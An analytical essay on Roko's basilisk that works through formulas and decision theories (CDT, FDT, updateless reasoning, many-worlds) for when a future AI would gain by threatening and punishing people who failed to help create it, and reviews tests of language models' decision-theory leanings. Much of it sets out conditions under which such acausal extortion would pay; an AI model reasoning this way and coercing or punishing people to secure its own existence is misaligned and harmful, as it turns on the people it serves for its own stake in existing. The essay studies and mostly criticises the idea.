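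The formula also helps answer the commenter's objection that someone who can't affect the AI's creation can't affect its acausal incentives either. The asker said only that one person probably could not *prevent* the AI's creation, which is different from having no effect on it.

A party that is 90% likely to win an election still has a reason to phone its supporters, because each extra vote makes victory very slightly more likely, even though no single supporter can prevent it by staying at home. The party should stop only when its lead is so large that the calls aren't worth making, and it has no reason to phone people who aren't allowed to vote.

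We can also apply the formula to one person at a time. Suppose the baseline measure is 0.9 and 10,000 people could each contribute an equal share of the 10^−6 that threats add. Each person's help is then worth 10^−10 to the AI. If each also accounts for an equal share of the AI's loss from carrying out punishments, it loses 10^−16 per world by punishing one of them. The AI therefore gains far more than it loses by threatening that person, even though no one person could come close to preventing its creation.

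If someone's help would add only 10^−17, that is less than the AI would lose by punishing them, so an AI that could set its policy person by person would leave them out. This is even clearer for someone whose help would add nothing, and the commenter is right about that person. But most people who say they can't stop AI mean that their influence is small, and a small influence can be enough to justify punishment when the AI would lose very little by it.

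### How much depends on the cost and on f

The AI could lose much more than a trillionth, because punishing people may have consequences beyond the energy it uses. The asker's later post considers an AI that meets another AI friendlier to living things, which might attack it for having tortured people. If that risk reduces what the threatener can expect to control by a millionth, c is 10^−6. At a baseline measure of 0.9, the gain is then 10^−6 and the loss is 0.9 × 10^−6, so the policy is barely worthwhile, and above about 0.91 it isn't worthwhile. The asker thought a millionth was probably a vast overestimate, but if the loss were that large, an AI could be "already likely" in the everyday sense and have no reason to threaten anyone.

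The same post suggests that the AI could save resources by punishing people only in worlds that have some rare, randomly distributed property, which in effect makes r smaller. If it punished people in one world in a thousand, the cost term would be a thousand times smaller, and the policy would be worthwhile until the remainder fell to about 10^−10. However, people who foresee the policy would also foresee that they will probably escape punishment. To keep the threat equally frightening, the AI would have to make the punishment worse, and if a punishment a thousand times worse takes a thousand times the resources, the AI saves nothing.

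Keeping f at 10^−5 while the baseline measure rises is also too simple. If somebody builds the AI in 99.9999% of worlds, the exceptions must be unusual. A war or an asteroid may have ended civilisation first in those worlds, so an extra engineer or donor would be no use. If f fell to 10^−7 in that case, the gain at 0.999999 would be only 10^−13, a tenth of the cost. Alternatively, governments in those worlds may have only just managed to agree on a ban, which a few more people on the AI's side could easily have prevented. So an AI needs to know why its creation is so likely before it can tell what threats would achieve.

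The same applies to the forecaster in the previous section whose 90% estimate depends on whether one method of building the AI works. The other 10% consists of worlds where that method fails, and if no other method would work in those worlds, f is close to zero.

Another commenter in the thread doubted that threats would achieve much anywhere. They argued that whether a particular AI comes to exist depends on the unknown course of AI development, and very little on how prominent that AI is in the minds of "largely clueless" humans. The asker agreed that the effect is tiny, but said elsewhere in the exchange that an AI would probably care about tiny differences in its chance of controlling an entire universe.

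The formula supports the asker, at least while the fraction lost to punishment is as small as a trillionth. At a baseline measure of 0.9, the AI gains from the policy if f is above about 9 × 10^−12. It's enough for threats to bring about the AI in one in a hundred billion of the worlds that would otherwise lack it. Showing that f is zero or negative would therefore be a much better objection than showing only that it is small.

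### Threats that provoke opposition

f is negative if threats lose the AI more worlds than they win. With f at −10^−5 and a baseline measure of 0.9, the policy lowers the AI's measure by 10^−6, and the AI pays for the punishments on top of that.

People raised this possibility as soon as Roko published his argument. According to the LessWrong post *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a participant called Gerard objected that threats of torture would produce not donations but a "bloodthirsty pitchfork-wielding mob" at the gates of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), the research organisation Yudkowsky co-founded. Roko replied that he was on the mob's side. He wanted to replace the proposed goal for a friendly AI, humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, with one that could not lead the AI to use such incentives against people working to reduce threats to human survival.

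Yudkowsky's response would have had the same effect. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* quotes a comment in which he said that if he had ever expected some design to behave this way, he would just build a different AI. Doing so lowers the threatening AI's measure without reducing the chance that some AI comes to exist.

Opposition is especially costly for an AI that is already likely. Threats can win worlds only from the remainder, whereas opposition takes away worlds that the AI would otherwise have had. Let g be the fraction of those that it loses, so that

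m1 = m0 + f(1 − m0) − g·m0

If an AI's baseline measure is 0.9, threats that secure its creation in 10^−5 of the remainder add 10^−6. Opposition cancels this gain if it prevents the AI's creation in slightly more than one in a million of the worlds where it would otherwise have existed. At a baseline of 0.999999, threats add 10^−11, and losing one world in a hundred billion cancels that gain. A better version of the reply that an AI with good prospects has no use for threats is that such an AI could gain little and lose a great deal by frightening people.

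The asker could answer that most people will never take the idea seriously enough to oppose it. The few who take it seriously may be afraid to oppose it, because the AI would presumably punish opponents first. If any sufficiently capable AI would make the threat, whatever its goals, builders can't escape it by switching designs. They would have to stop building such AIs, which is much harder to organise.

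There isn't much evidence either way. Roko's and Yudkowsky's responses both suggest that people would oppose the AI. But they were commenting on a thought experiment that many readers found implausible, so their responses are weak evidence of how people would behave if they really expected the punishment. The asker's evidence for a positive f is that some people find the idea compelling and a few of them seem likely to act on it. Nobody knows whether opponents or helpers would have more effect on whether the AI exists, and the value of the whole policy depends on this if punishment takes few resources and the AI's creation is not close to certain.

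### Some AI and this AI

We cannot infer the baseline measure of any particular AI from a forecast that advanced AI is coming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, asked a panel of experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), under a definition that requires it to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

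That figure is the measure of worlds where *some* such AI exists. Suppose it is right, and that 1,000 AIs with different goals are equally likely to be the one that arrives. Each then has a baseline measure of 0.0008, compared with 0.7992 for worlds where one of the other 999 exists and 0.2 for worlds with no such AI. None of the 1,000 is "already likely", so the reply that a likely AI gains nothing from threats doesn't apply to any of them.

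However, even if an AI's baseline measure is small, its threats may do little to increase it. Somebody who helps today can usually help only AI research in general. Suppose one of these AIs' threats lead people to do that, and some AI is then created in 10^−5 of the worlds that would otherwise have none. The chance that some AI is created rises from 0.8 to 0.800002. If the increase of 2 × 10^−6 is divided equally, the AI that made the threat gains 2 × 10^−9, and the other 999 gain the rest without having to punish anyone. The threatening AI's gain is about 5,000 times smaller than if its threats had led to its creation in 10^−5 of *all* the worlds that lack it.

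With punishment at a trillionth this is still a good bargain, because the AI pays only in the few worlds where it exists. But it's hard to see why people would respond so strongly to an AI that has less than one chance in a thousand of arriving, so f would probably be lower as well. To do better, the AI needs people to favour it over the others, which they can do only if they know something about which AI it is. (The others might make threats of their own, which is a further complication.)

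The commenter who doubted that threats would achieve much argued that if many AIs are possible, making one more likely makes another less likely, and if only one is possible, it has no reason to extort anybody. The second claim is too strong, because even if only one AI were possible and it had an 80% chance of existing, it could still gain existence in the remaining worlds, which have a measure of 0.2.

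The asker answered the first half by questioning whether the AIs are separate. A superintelligence that had turned out very slightly different would probably think of itself as almost the same being, much as people don't think they become someone else when they lose a brain cell. The asker also proposed treating "some AI that humanity creates" as a category whose members share an interest in extorting humans.

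If we count similar AIs as one, the baseline measure rises towards 0.8. But the commenter pointed out that if a person's help only changes which of several nearly identical AIs arrives, none of them has a reason to threaten that person. In the formula, this lowers V, the difference the AI's existence makes by its own standards, because a similar AI would pursue nearly the same goals anyway. V is 10^−6 in worlds where the similar AI would achieve all but a millionth of what this one wants. If all the worlds the AI could gain through threats were like that, the policy would stop being worthwhile at a baseline measure of about 0.91, even with punishment at a trillionth.

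The asker therefore can't assume both that the AIs are nearly the same and that each gains a lot by replacing another. If they are very similar, nearly all the gain has to come from worlds that would otherwise have no AI of that kind. Very different AIs would each gain a lot from replacing the others, but they would have a much weaker shared interest in making threats because, although they would all like to exist, in most worlds they can't all get what they want.

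### Earlier creation

The calculation so far includes only what the AI gains by existing in more worlds. Like Roko's benevolent AI, it may also want people to build it sooner, and it would still have that motive if its creation were certain.

Let e be the average value to the AI of the time that threats save in worlds where it would exist anyway. The value of the policy is then

(m1 − m0)V + m0·e − m1·r·c

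When m0 reaches 1, threats can't add any worlds in which the AI exists, and the formula reduces to e − r·c. If the AI gains more from the time saved than it loses by carrying out the punishments, threats benefit it even if it was certain to exist, so there is no threshold near certainty above which they stop being worthwhile.

Even an AI with no sympathy for anyone could want to be created sooner, because the accelerating expansion of the universe keeps moving distant galaxies beyond its reach. In a comment about when a hostile AI would act, Yudkowsky imagined it waiting while its chance of success rose from 90% to 99% to 99.9999%, until any further improvement mattered less than the galaxies it would lose by waiting. His comment is about an AI that already exists, but the same trade-off applies to an AI's creation. When an AI is already nearly certain to be created, it gains very little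 from making its creation more likely and may gain more from making it happen sooner.

Suppose each year of delay reduces what the AI can achieve by a billionth. With c at a trillionth and r at 1, threats would have to bring its creation forward by a thousandth of a year, or about nine hours, which isn't much. If 100,000 engineers would take ten years to build the AI, and progress were proportional to their number, ten more engineers would save about nine hours.

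So the asker's case is stronger if it includes time as well as measure, but this requires an AI that cares about delay. An AI that only wants a theorem to be proved at some point gains nothing from being created earlier, as long as it will be created. Opposition can also delay the project, and a public campaign that held it up by one day would lose more than twice the time those ten engineers would save.

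The AI that arrives earlier also may not be the same one. A project that finishes five years ahead of schedule will have used different hardware and data, and probably different people, and the AI it produces may have different goals. In that case the AI that would have arrived on the original date hasn't gained five years, because people have built something else in its place.

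## Testing whether an AI that already exists would act to secure its creation

The calculation in the previous section assumed that the AI would carry out its threat. Most commenters on Roko's post thought it would not, because by the time an AI can punish anyone, it already exists, which is what the threat was meant to achieve.

### Why punishment seems pointless afterwards

A shopkeeper who takes a thief to court may spend more on lawyers than the goods were worth, but other customers will hear about it and steal less. The AI has no later customers. Everyone whose help could have led to its creation has either helped or not, and people need to create it only once. (It might punish people to frighten others it must deal with afterwards, but that is an ordinary causal reason and has nothing to do with how it came to exist.)

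An AI that follows CDT has nothing to gain by punishing people, so it leaves them alone, however small the loss *c* from punishing them. By contrast, an AI that follows FDT treats its choice as determining what people predicted when they worked out what it would do. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which defends FDT, applies similar reasoning to twins who run the same algorithm. It argues that you control your own algorithm, since you are free to choose either way, and so you also control your twin's.

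Whether the AI then punishes anyone depends on how it uses the knowledge that it exists. If it conditions on that knowledge before choosing, its creation in this world is fixed whatever it chooses, so punishing would only be a loss. If it is updateless, the formula from the previous section applies. At a baseline measure of 0.9, the AI gains 10^−6 from the policy and loses about 10^−12. An updateless AI can agree that punishment achieves nothing from now on and still carry it out, just as the updateless player leaves the $1,000 behind even though the million is visible.

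Even an updateless AI has a reason to punish only if people's forecasts depend on what it would actually do. The asker thought they do, because the same decision algorithm runs in the person and in the AI. This is partly right, since a chess novice can often predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen when both can see why it is a good move. But if the grandmaster has noticed a deep reason not to recapture, the novice will still predict the recapture. A person thinking about a superintelligence is in the novice's position. If the AI has some subtle reason not to punish, the person will probably have expected punishment anyway, and the AI will have received the help without having to punish anyone.

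Suppose that a policy of not punishing would have removed only a share *k* of the help. The gain from actually punishing is then *k* × *f*(1 − m0)V, and the loss is the same as before. At a baseline of 0.9, if the loss is a trillionth, the policy is worthwhile when *k* is above about one in a million, so even a very loose connection between the forecast and the AI's policy is enough. If the loss is a millionth, *k* has to be above 0.9, and a connection that close is hard to believe when a human is trying to predict a superintelligence.

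### An AI that might be somebody's forecast

Even a CDT agent could come to punish people if it thinks it might be a simulation used to predict its behaviour. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, discuss a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor simulates the player, who thinks they are equally likely to be the real player or the simulated one. Taking only one box causes the predictor to put $1 million in the opaque box if the player is simulated, and loses the player $1,000 if they are real. Taking one box is therefore better by $499,500 on average, so a CDT player does it for purely causal reasons. Cooper and colleagues prove that beliefs of this kind can reconcile CDT with the policy that looks best beforehand in a wide range of problems, though not all.

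An AI could similarly reason that it may exist only in the mind of someone deciding whether to help create it. In the earlier example, one person's help was worth 10^−10 to the AI, and the AI would lose 10^−16 by punishing that person. If the AI's goals concern the world outside that person's head, punishing is worthwhile once the AI thinks there is more than about a one in a million chance that it is the imagined version.

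An AI that already exists has excellent evidence that it isn't a thought in a human brain. A person who imagines a superintelligence doesn't carry out its calculations, so an AI that has just factored a number with hundreds of digits can be almost certain that it isn't being imagined. Cooper and colleagues mention that an agent might identify with a prediction of itself even without a literal simulation, because the prediction will match its behaviour exactly. This argument is weak here because a human's rough guess about an AI doesn't match its behaviour exactly.

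### Prometheus and evolution

*You're in Newcomb's Box*, a LessWrong post from 2011, changes Newcomb's problem so that the player's own existence is at stake, as the AI's is here, and not only money. There are two boxes, each containing $100, and you may take both or only Box B. Before you choose, a trustworthy being tells you that a god called Prometheus created you. Prometheus looked through blueprints for possible human embryos and created only those he guessed would become people who take only Box B in this situation. His guesses were very accurate, though not perfect.

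Taking only Box B costs you $100. Someone who follows CDT takes both boxes, because Prometheus finished his work long ago. Someone who conditions on existing also takes both. An updateless person who is glad to exist leaves the $100, because people with that policy are much more likely to have existed. The post also mentions people who would hate to cease existing but, unlike an AI with a creation incentive, wouldn't mind never having existed. They have no reason to give up the $100 under any theory.

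The commenter ArisKatsaris proposed a version with higher stakes, in which Prometheus creates only people he expects to choose self-mutilation over a million dollars. If Prometheus's predictions are right 99.99% of the time, there may be 10,000 people who mutilate themselves for every one who takes the money. ArisKatsaris would still take the money, because he already knows which of these people he is. The AI's sacrifice is much closer to losing $100 than to mutilation, so the example has less force against the AI than against us. But if ArisKatsaris's reason is good, it applies however large the sacrifice.

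The post then replaces Prometheus with evolution. You exist because your ancestors had children, and evolution tends to produce creatures that reproduce. If you should leave the $100 to secure your existence, it seems you should also have as many children as possible, even by immoral means. The post presents this as an argument for readers to refute, not as a recommendation.

One commenter answered that the evolution case is the smoking lesion problem. In that thought experiment, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion makes people more likely to smoke and also gives them cancer. Someone who likes smoking might as well smoke, since abstaining wouldn't remove the lesion. CDT and FDT agree on this. People often say that evidential decision theory (EDT), which favors the act that would be the best news to learn you had chosen, recommends abstaining, though its defenders dispute that. On this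 comparison, genes for virtue are like the lesion, because they made your birth less likely. Acting virtuously is like smoking, because it may be evidence that you carry those genes but can't affect whether your ancestors reproduced.

Another participant thought the case was closer to Newcomb's problem, because the lesion produces only an urge, which a person can consider and then follow or resist, whereas a decision about having children comes from the whole decision procedure. Someone replied that your decision affects whether your genes are passed on *after* you, not whether they were passed on *before* you. Someone else tried to restore the link between your decision and your ancestors' decisions by imagining a single gene that makes its carriers decide not to reproduce. If you had it, your ancestors would have had it too, and you wouldn't be here. But anyone who exists and has such a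 gene can see that their ancestors reproduced despite it.

That last answer starts from the fact that the person exists, and a participant objected that the same reasoning would lead you to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem whenever the boxes are transparent. That is true, so the answer can't persuade anyone who is updateless. A better objection to the evolution case is that evolution doesn't model anybody. Nothing in your ancestors' history predicted what you would decide after reading a post about decision theory, so under FDT there is no prediction for your decision to control.

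An AI's history partly resembles each case. Companies build AI for profit and from fear of competitors, and engineers keep the designs that do well on tests. None of that involves asking whether the finished AI will punish people for failing to help, and to that extent the AI is like someone whom evolution produced. Only people who think about the AI's policy, and help because of what they conclude, are like Prometheus. The threat is aimed at these people, but they are probably a tiny part of the reason the AI exists.

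### Schwarz's Procreation case

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT for a journal, used a similar case to argue against the theory in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In it, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, there is a significant chance he would never have been born, and he would prefer a miserable life to none. Following FDT, he therefore has children and is miserable. A man who follows CDT sees that he has already been born, so he has no children and is happy.

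In *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, LessWrong user Heighn assumes that a life without children is worth $1,000,000 to the man and a life with children is worth $100,000. If FDT recommends having children, he exists with a probability of 0.99, so the recommendation is worth $99,000 on average. If FDT recommends not having them, he exists with a probability of 0.01, so the recommendation is worth $10,000 on average. The CDT follower's father followed FDT and had him, so having children is worth $100,000 to him and not having them is worth $1,000,000.

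Heighn objects that the FDT follower and the CDT follower face different problems. The FDT follower's existence depends on his own theory, while the CDT follower's does not, because his father followed FDT. A comment under Schwarz's post had made the same objection in January 2022. One could just as easily rig the case against CDT by giving everyone a father who followed CDT.

In Heighn's fairer version, Procreation*, the father follows the same decision theory as the son. The FDT son still gets $99,000 on average. The CDT son would refuse to have children, but his father would have refused too, so the son almost certainly doesn't exist. On the same figures, his average is $10,000. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn was surprised that Schwarz hadn't noticed that the original was unfair.

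Schwarz had already disputed the standard behind this complaint. In January 2019 he told another commenter that average success across a population is not an adequate test of a theory. He preferred to ask which theory gives better results across many decision problems, however people came to face them. By that test, selfish CDT agents generally do better, although he admitted he couldn't prove it was the right test. In his referee's report, he also observed that supporters of CDT would call the ordinary Newcomb problem unfair, because the outcome depends on what is in the opaque box, which the player can't control. So it is hard to specify a "fair" problem without first deciding which theory is correct.

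A separate objection is that nobody could be in the situation Schwarz describes. The father's birth didn't depend on his choice unless the grandfather had faced the choice too, and so on back through the family. Some first ancestor would have had no reason to accept a miserable life, and the whole family would then not exist. Schwarz replied in 2022 that this misreads him, because he had said only that the man has *reason to believe* his father faced the same choice, which can be true even if the father didn't. The AI's case avoids this regress because the people who forecast its behaviour owe their existence to their parents, not to a policy of punishing.

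The two tests also give different results for the AI. Among AIs that exist and have somebody to punish, those that don't punish are better off by *c* in every case. If we instead count the worlds in which each kind of AI exists, the policy of punishing raises their measure from 0.9 to 0.900001 for a negligible loss. Schwarz allows that it can make sense to ask which decision rule an engineer should give an agent for it to do best over its lifetime. But a lifetime begins once the agent exists, so even this test doesn't count coming into existence as a benefit of punishing. Real engineers also build AIs for their own purposes, and have no reason to choose the decision rule that maximises an AI's measure.

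Schwarz suggests that changing what agents care about could also make them behave as FDT recommends. A vengeful CDT agent will retaliate because it likes retaliating. Likewise, an AI that liked punishing people who hadn't helped would follow through without any acausal reasoning. Heighn compares this to improving a chess program by declaring the opening position a win. That may be a fair criticism of CDT, but it doesn't show that nobody could build a vengeful AI. The asker would still need a reason to expect the AI to be vengeful, because the argument was supposed to work for almost any goals, and most goals don't include a liking for revenge.

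### What many worlds add

The same objection came up again under Heighn's post, where a commenter didn't see how FDT could win in Procreation* when the son making the decision already exists. Heighn replied that the decision procedure runs either once or twice. If its output is to have children, it runs first in the father and then in the son. If its output is not to have children, it runs only in the father, and the son never exists. If we insist that the son exists, his choice is already fixed, because it is the same as his father's.

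*Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* takes the opposing view that once a person exists, the percentage of agents of their type who exist doesn't matter to them, so they have no reason to give up something valuable. *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3* discusses a related case in which a predictor creates only people who will cut off their own legs. Heighn accepts that cutting off one's legs can be right in this case, provided that the person's decision procedure runs in the predictor's head before the predictor decides whether to create them.

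The commenter under Heighn's post also said that a person can't be unsure whether they exist, but can be unsure how many branches they exist in. The objection would fail if people should care about that number, so anyone who says that FDT wins has to argue that they should.

If the many-worlds interpretation is correct, an AI that already exists could still gain by acting to secure its creation. Even after conditioning on everything it has observed, including that people built it, the AI doesn't know its measure across the branches that separated from its own before it was created. In some of those branches, people who were thinking about its policy had not yet decided whether to help create it. If their forecasts depend on its decision procedure, its choice now may determine whether its measure is 0.9 or 0.900001. This gives the asker a better argument than an appeal to updatelessness, because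 the AI doesn't have to pretend that it might not exist.

*Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes two cases in which an agent chooses as it would have chosen long ago. In the first, the agent itself benefits, while in the second, the benefit goes to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes exist. Counterfactual mugging is an example of the second. A predictor tosses a coin, and when it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. It explains that you would have received $10,000 on heads, but only if you were the kind of person who pays on tails. You know the coin landed tails, so if you pay, only a version of you that never existed benefits.

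If there is only one world, an AI that punishes people uses resources for the sake of versions of itself that are merely possible. If there are many branches, those versions are real, but the AI is using its resources to help them exist in branches it can never reach. It must therefore have goals that extend beyond its own branch. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in all of reality has such goals, whereas an AI that wants as many as possible within reach of its own machines doesn't.

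| How the AI decides | One real world | Many real branches, and the AI cares about all of them |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | does not punish | does not punish |
| FDT, after conditioning on its existence | does not punish | may punish |
| FDT, updateless | may punish | may punish |

(The table leaves aside vengeful AIs and AIs that suspect they are somebody's forecast.)

The AI may gain by punishing even if it cares only slightly about the other branches. Suppose it gives a share *b* of its concern to all the branches together, weighted by measure, and the rest to its own branch alone. Punishing loses it (1 − *b*)*c* through its concern for its own branch alone, and gains it *b* times the value of the policy through its concern for all the branches. With the earlier figures, the value of the policy was about 10^−6. If *c* is 10^−12, the AI breaks even when *b* is about 10^−6. If *c* is 10^−6, the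 value of the policy falls to 10^−7, and the AI breaks even only when *b* is about 0.91.

So when punishment takes very few resources, an AI that cared almost entirely about its own branch could still have a reason to follow through. This is the strongest form of the asker's argument, but the other conditions still apply: the branches have to be real, extra help has to make a difference in some of them, and the forecasts there have to depend on the AI's decision. Also, *b* could be zero. A goal such as running a factory well doesn't usually extend to factories in other branches, and it isn't obvious that greater intelligence would change that.

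### Which decision theory the AI would have

In the question thread, the asker claimed that acausal threats are instrumentally convergent, meaning they are useful for almost any final goal, so very different AIs would all end up making them. A participant disagreed, arguing that an agent that starts with causal decision theory (CDT) has a reason to become one that keeps acausal bargains, but only bargains that begin after it changes itself.

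Suppose a CDT agent learns on Monday that it will face Newcomb's problem on Friday, and that the predictor will examine it on Wednesday. If it rewrites itself on Monday to take one box, the predictor will see this and put a million dollars in the opaque box. CDT recommends the rewrite because it *causes* the agent to get the million. Now suppose the predictor examined the agent last Saturday. Nothing the agent does on Monday can change what the predictor saw, so it has no reason to rewrite itself for this predictor, and on Friday it takes both boxes. An agent that rewrites itself on CDT's advice will therefore take one box only when the predictor examines it after the rewrite.

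Anyone who could help create the AI must form their forecast before it exists. A CDT AI therefore always comes too late to have a reason to fulfil that forecast, even if it rewrites itself in its first second. Cooper and colleagues similarly point out that when a predictor relies on a player's DNA at birth, CDT still recommends taking both boxes from any standpoint after the birth.

The asker suggested two ways around this. The AI might have learned timeless decision theory before it became superintelligent, and would then have no reason to go back. Or a superintelligent CDT agent might realise that switching could let it exist in a larger proportion of possible worlds. The participant replied that learning about a theory is not the same as adopting it, and that CDT doesn't consider possible worlds in that way. The second objection seems decisive, because a CDT agent evaluates the switch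 by its effects, and switching now doesn't cause anyone in the past, or in a branch that split off earlier, to build it.

The first suggestion is harder to dismiss, because an AI might never have followed CDT. The participant accepted that an agent could reason in the asker's way, approve of its own reasoning and be highly effective, but denied that an agent would reason this way unless someone built it to. The asker replied that timeless agents do just as well in competition, and asked what process would select for agents that disregard past forecasts without also selecting for agents that honour them.

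This shifts the burden of proof but doesn't meet it. Building and testing an AI reveals almost nothing about how it would treat people who failed to help create it, so testing would tend neither to remove the disposition nor to produce it. The asker also conceded that selection doesn't favour timeless decision theory over causal decision theory if an AI's goals don't include increasing the proportion of worlds it exists in.

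Another kind of selection helps the asker only slightly. If punishing AIs exist in more worlds, an AI we meet is more likely to be a punishing one. But a measure of 0.900001 instead of 0.9 makes that likelier by about one part in a million. The probability depends almost entirely on how common punishing AIs are to begin with.

### How language models answer Newcomb-like problems

Language models are the most advanced AIs available to test, and most of them take one box in Newcomb's problem. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, from June 2025, reports that result for the leading models of the time. None named FDT as its reason, though some of their explanations resembled it and others appealed to EDT. The post warns that a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones.

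*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* (2026) repeated the exercise with seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. All seven took one box. The author also asked whether they would change their answer if the prize in the opaque box were $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, taking one box is then worth about $991 on average, and taking both is worth about $1,010. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both. Grok did the same calculation and stayed with one box. All the models that answered the smoking lesion problem chose to smoke, and the combination of smoking and taking one box fits FDT. The test was informal and used few prompts, and the author notes that the wording may have influenced the results.

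DTBench, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, is a larger set of questions. The research organisation Epoch AI describes it as 537 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers, and the other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box.

*Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 4.7, describes a nearly linear trend on Anthropic's graph. The better a model understood decision theory, the more often it gave the answers associated with EDT. In the comments, people who worked on the dataset explained that EDT and FDT almost always agree on its questions, so the trend could equally well be towards FDT. They hoped to add questions that measure updatelessness separately.

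That missing measurement is the important one for the present question, because a model can take one box when the box is opaque and still take both when it can see the million. Only the choice made after seeing the million resembles that of an AI that knows it exists. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) includes a sample question that comes closer to testing this. Alice is about to play the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, and the model has to say whether she should buy and wear a sleep mask. If Alice knows she would take both boxes if she saw that they were full, she may do better by not looking. But a model could give the right answer about Alice without being updateless itself.

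Training can also change these attitudes fairly easily. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, researchers had Kimi K2.6, a Chinese language model, play games against copies of itself. Each copy got one point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, it got two points and the cooperator lost one. The researchers sampled 16 attempts at a time, scored each against the others, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

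Suppose 12 of the 16 attempts cooperate and 4 defect. A cooperator meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, and averages about 0.47 points. A defector meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, and averages 1.6. Training therefore reinforces defection, even though each attempt would score 1 if all cooperated and 0 if all defected. After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT is the correct theory. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way.

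This partly answers the asker's question about selection. Competition between copies can favour CDT even when the copies would all do better without it, so training won't necessarily produce timeless agents just because they "win". However, the researchers designed the games to make the effect easy to observe, and they say companies are unlikely to train their models on anything so direct. They also asked two comparison models that hadn't been trained on the games, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which decision theory is correct, and each chose FDT 100 times out of 100.

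Even that unanimous answer is very little evidence that a model would follow through. A model can endorse FDT in conversation because it has read a great deal about it. Nobody has tested whether a model that endorses FDT would give up something it wanted to honour a forecast made before it existed. Seventy training steps were also enough to change Kimi's opinion, and a future AI may be trained quite differently.

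## Testing whether the punishment depends on the target's choice

Even if an AI carries out its threats, they give a person a reason to act only if the punishment depends on what that person does. One commenter in the question thread made this point by asking how likely the AI would be to punish you if you helped it, and how likely if you refused. The commenter thought the difference was close to zero and put the overall danger at about one in ten billion. The person who posted the question thought the difference was almost certainly more than one in a thousand.

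We can split this difference into parts. Let F be the probability that the AI exists and punishes people for refusing, *t* the chance that it then picks out someone who refused, and *u* the chance that it picks out someone who helped by mistake. Refusing raises a person's risk by

F × (*t* − *u*)

If F is 0.01, *t* is 0.9 and *u* is 0.1, refusing adds 0.008. If the AI hurts people regardless of what they did, *t* equals *u* and refusing adds nothing, however large F is. Many fears about AI involve this kind of harm, which would be terrible but gives nobody a reason to help build the AI.

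F depends partly on how well people can predict the AI's behaviour, because an updateless AI has a reason to punish only if their predictions depend on what it would do. *t* and *u* depend on what the AI can find out about people. The asker's comparison with Newcomb's problem is about F.

### The person as predictor

In that comparison, the person thinking about the AI is the predictor and the AI is the player. The asker thinks one decision procedure runs in both of them and makes a single choice in "logical time", which determines both whether the AI punishes and what the person expects.

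The asker admitted that people's imperfect predictions weaken the threat, but did not think they ruled it out.

The weakness is more serious than a few wrong forecasts, because the person follows only the opening of the AI's reasoning. Their guess about what the AI will decide may be right, but they would have made the same guess if the reasoning had begun the same way and led to a different decision.

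### How the AI could get the help without punishing anyone

Someone who puts an alarm company's sticker in the window without buying an alarm gets much of the protection for very little money, as long as burglars can't tell the difference. The best objection to the asker is that the AI is in the same position.

The AI benefits when people expect it to punish, because some of them help it. That benefit comes entirely from what they expect. Nobody living before the AI can tell an AI that will punish from one that won't, since both would want to exist and both would want people to expect punishment. People would therefore have helped just as much if the AI were the kind that doesn't punish, so it can have their help without spending resources on punishing anyone.

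This differs from the complaint that punishment is wasted once the AI exists, which applies only to AIs with certain decision theories. Even an updateless AI, which compares whole policies using its prior, will prefer not to punish, because not punishing brings in as much help and uses fewer resources.

Yudkowsky made this objection in a 2014 statement that *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes. He compared the threat to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, with the same incentives as the games Kimi's copies played. His own decision theory recommends cooperating if each player knows enough about the other. But a player does best by secretly defecting while the other cooperates, believing that the player will cooperate only if they do. Each player needs very strong knowledge of the other to rule this out. An AI defects in this sense if it lets people expect punishment but doesn't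 carry it out.

Yudkowsky thought that two AIs with detailed knowledge of each other might solve this problem. He did not think anyone on Earth, himself included, knew enough to become a target even by trying. He also asked why anyone would make the effort, since all it could do is give the AI a reason to carry out its threat. (He mentioned that there were other obstacles, which he left out in case this one had a flaw.)

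Burglars can learn from experience that many security stickers are fake. But nobody considering the AI's threat has seen how earlier AIs treated people who refused, so the AI wouldn't lose credibility by bluffing.

### How accurate the person has to be

The asker replies that a rough model of the AI may be enough, and the earlier calculation gives this some support. With the loss from punishment at a trillionth, a connection of one part in a million between people's forecasts and the AI's policy was enough to make punishing worthwhile. Someone who was equally good at recognising an AI that would punish and one that wouldn't would have to be right only about 50.00005% of the time. So the objection that people are bad at predicting superintelligences works only if their forecasts are almost exactly as good as a coin toss.

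However, the forecasts must be accurate because of the AI's policy, which isn't why the reader who suspects the butler is right. If everyone who hears of the threat expects punishment, and the AI does punish, all their forecasts are correct. But the AI gains nothing by punishing them, because they would have expected the same thing from an AI that was going to leave them alone.

The asker compared predicting the AI to predicting a chess engine. Nobody can foresee the engine's exact moves, but anyone who knows the rules can expect it to sacrifice a pawn more readily than a queen. This rough forecast has the right kind of dependence because the rules explain both the forecast and the engine's play, and both would be different if the queen were a weak piece.

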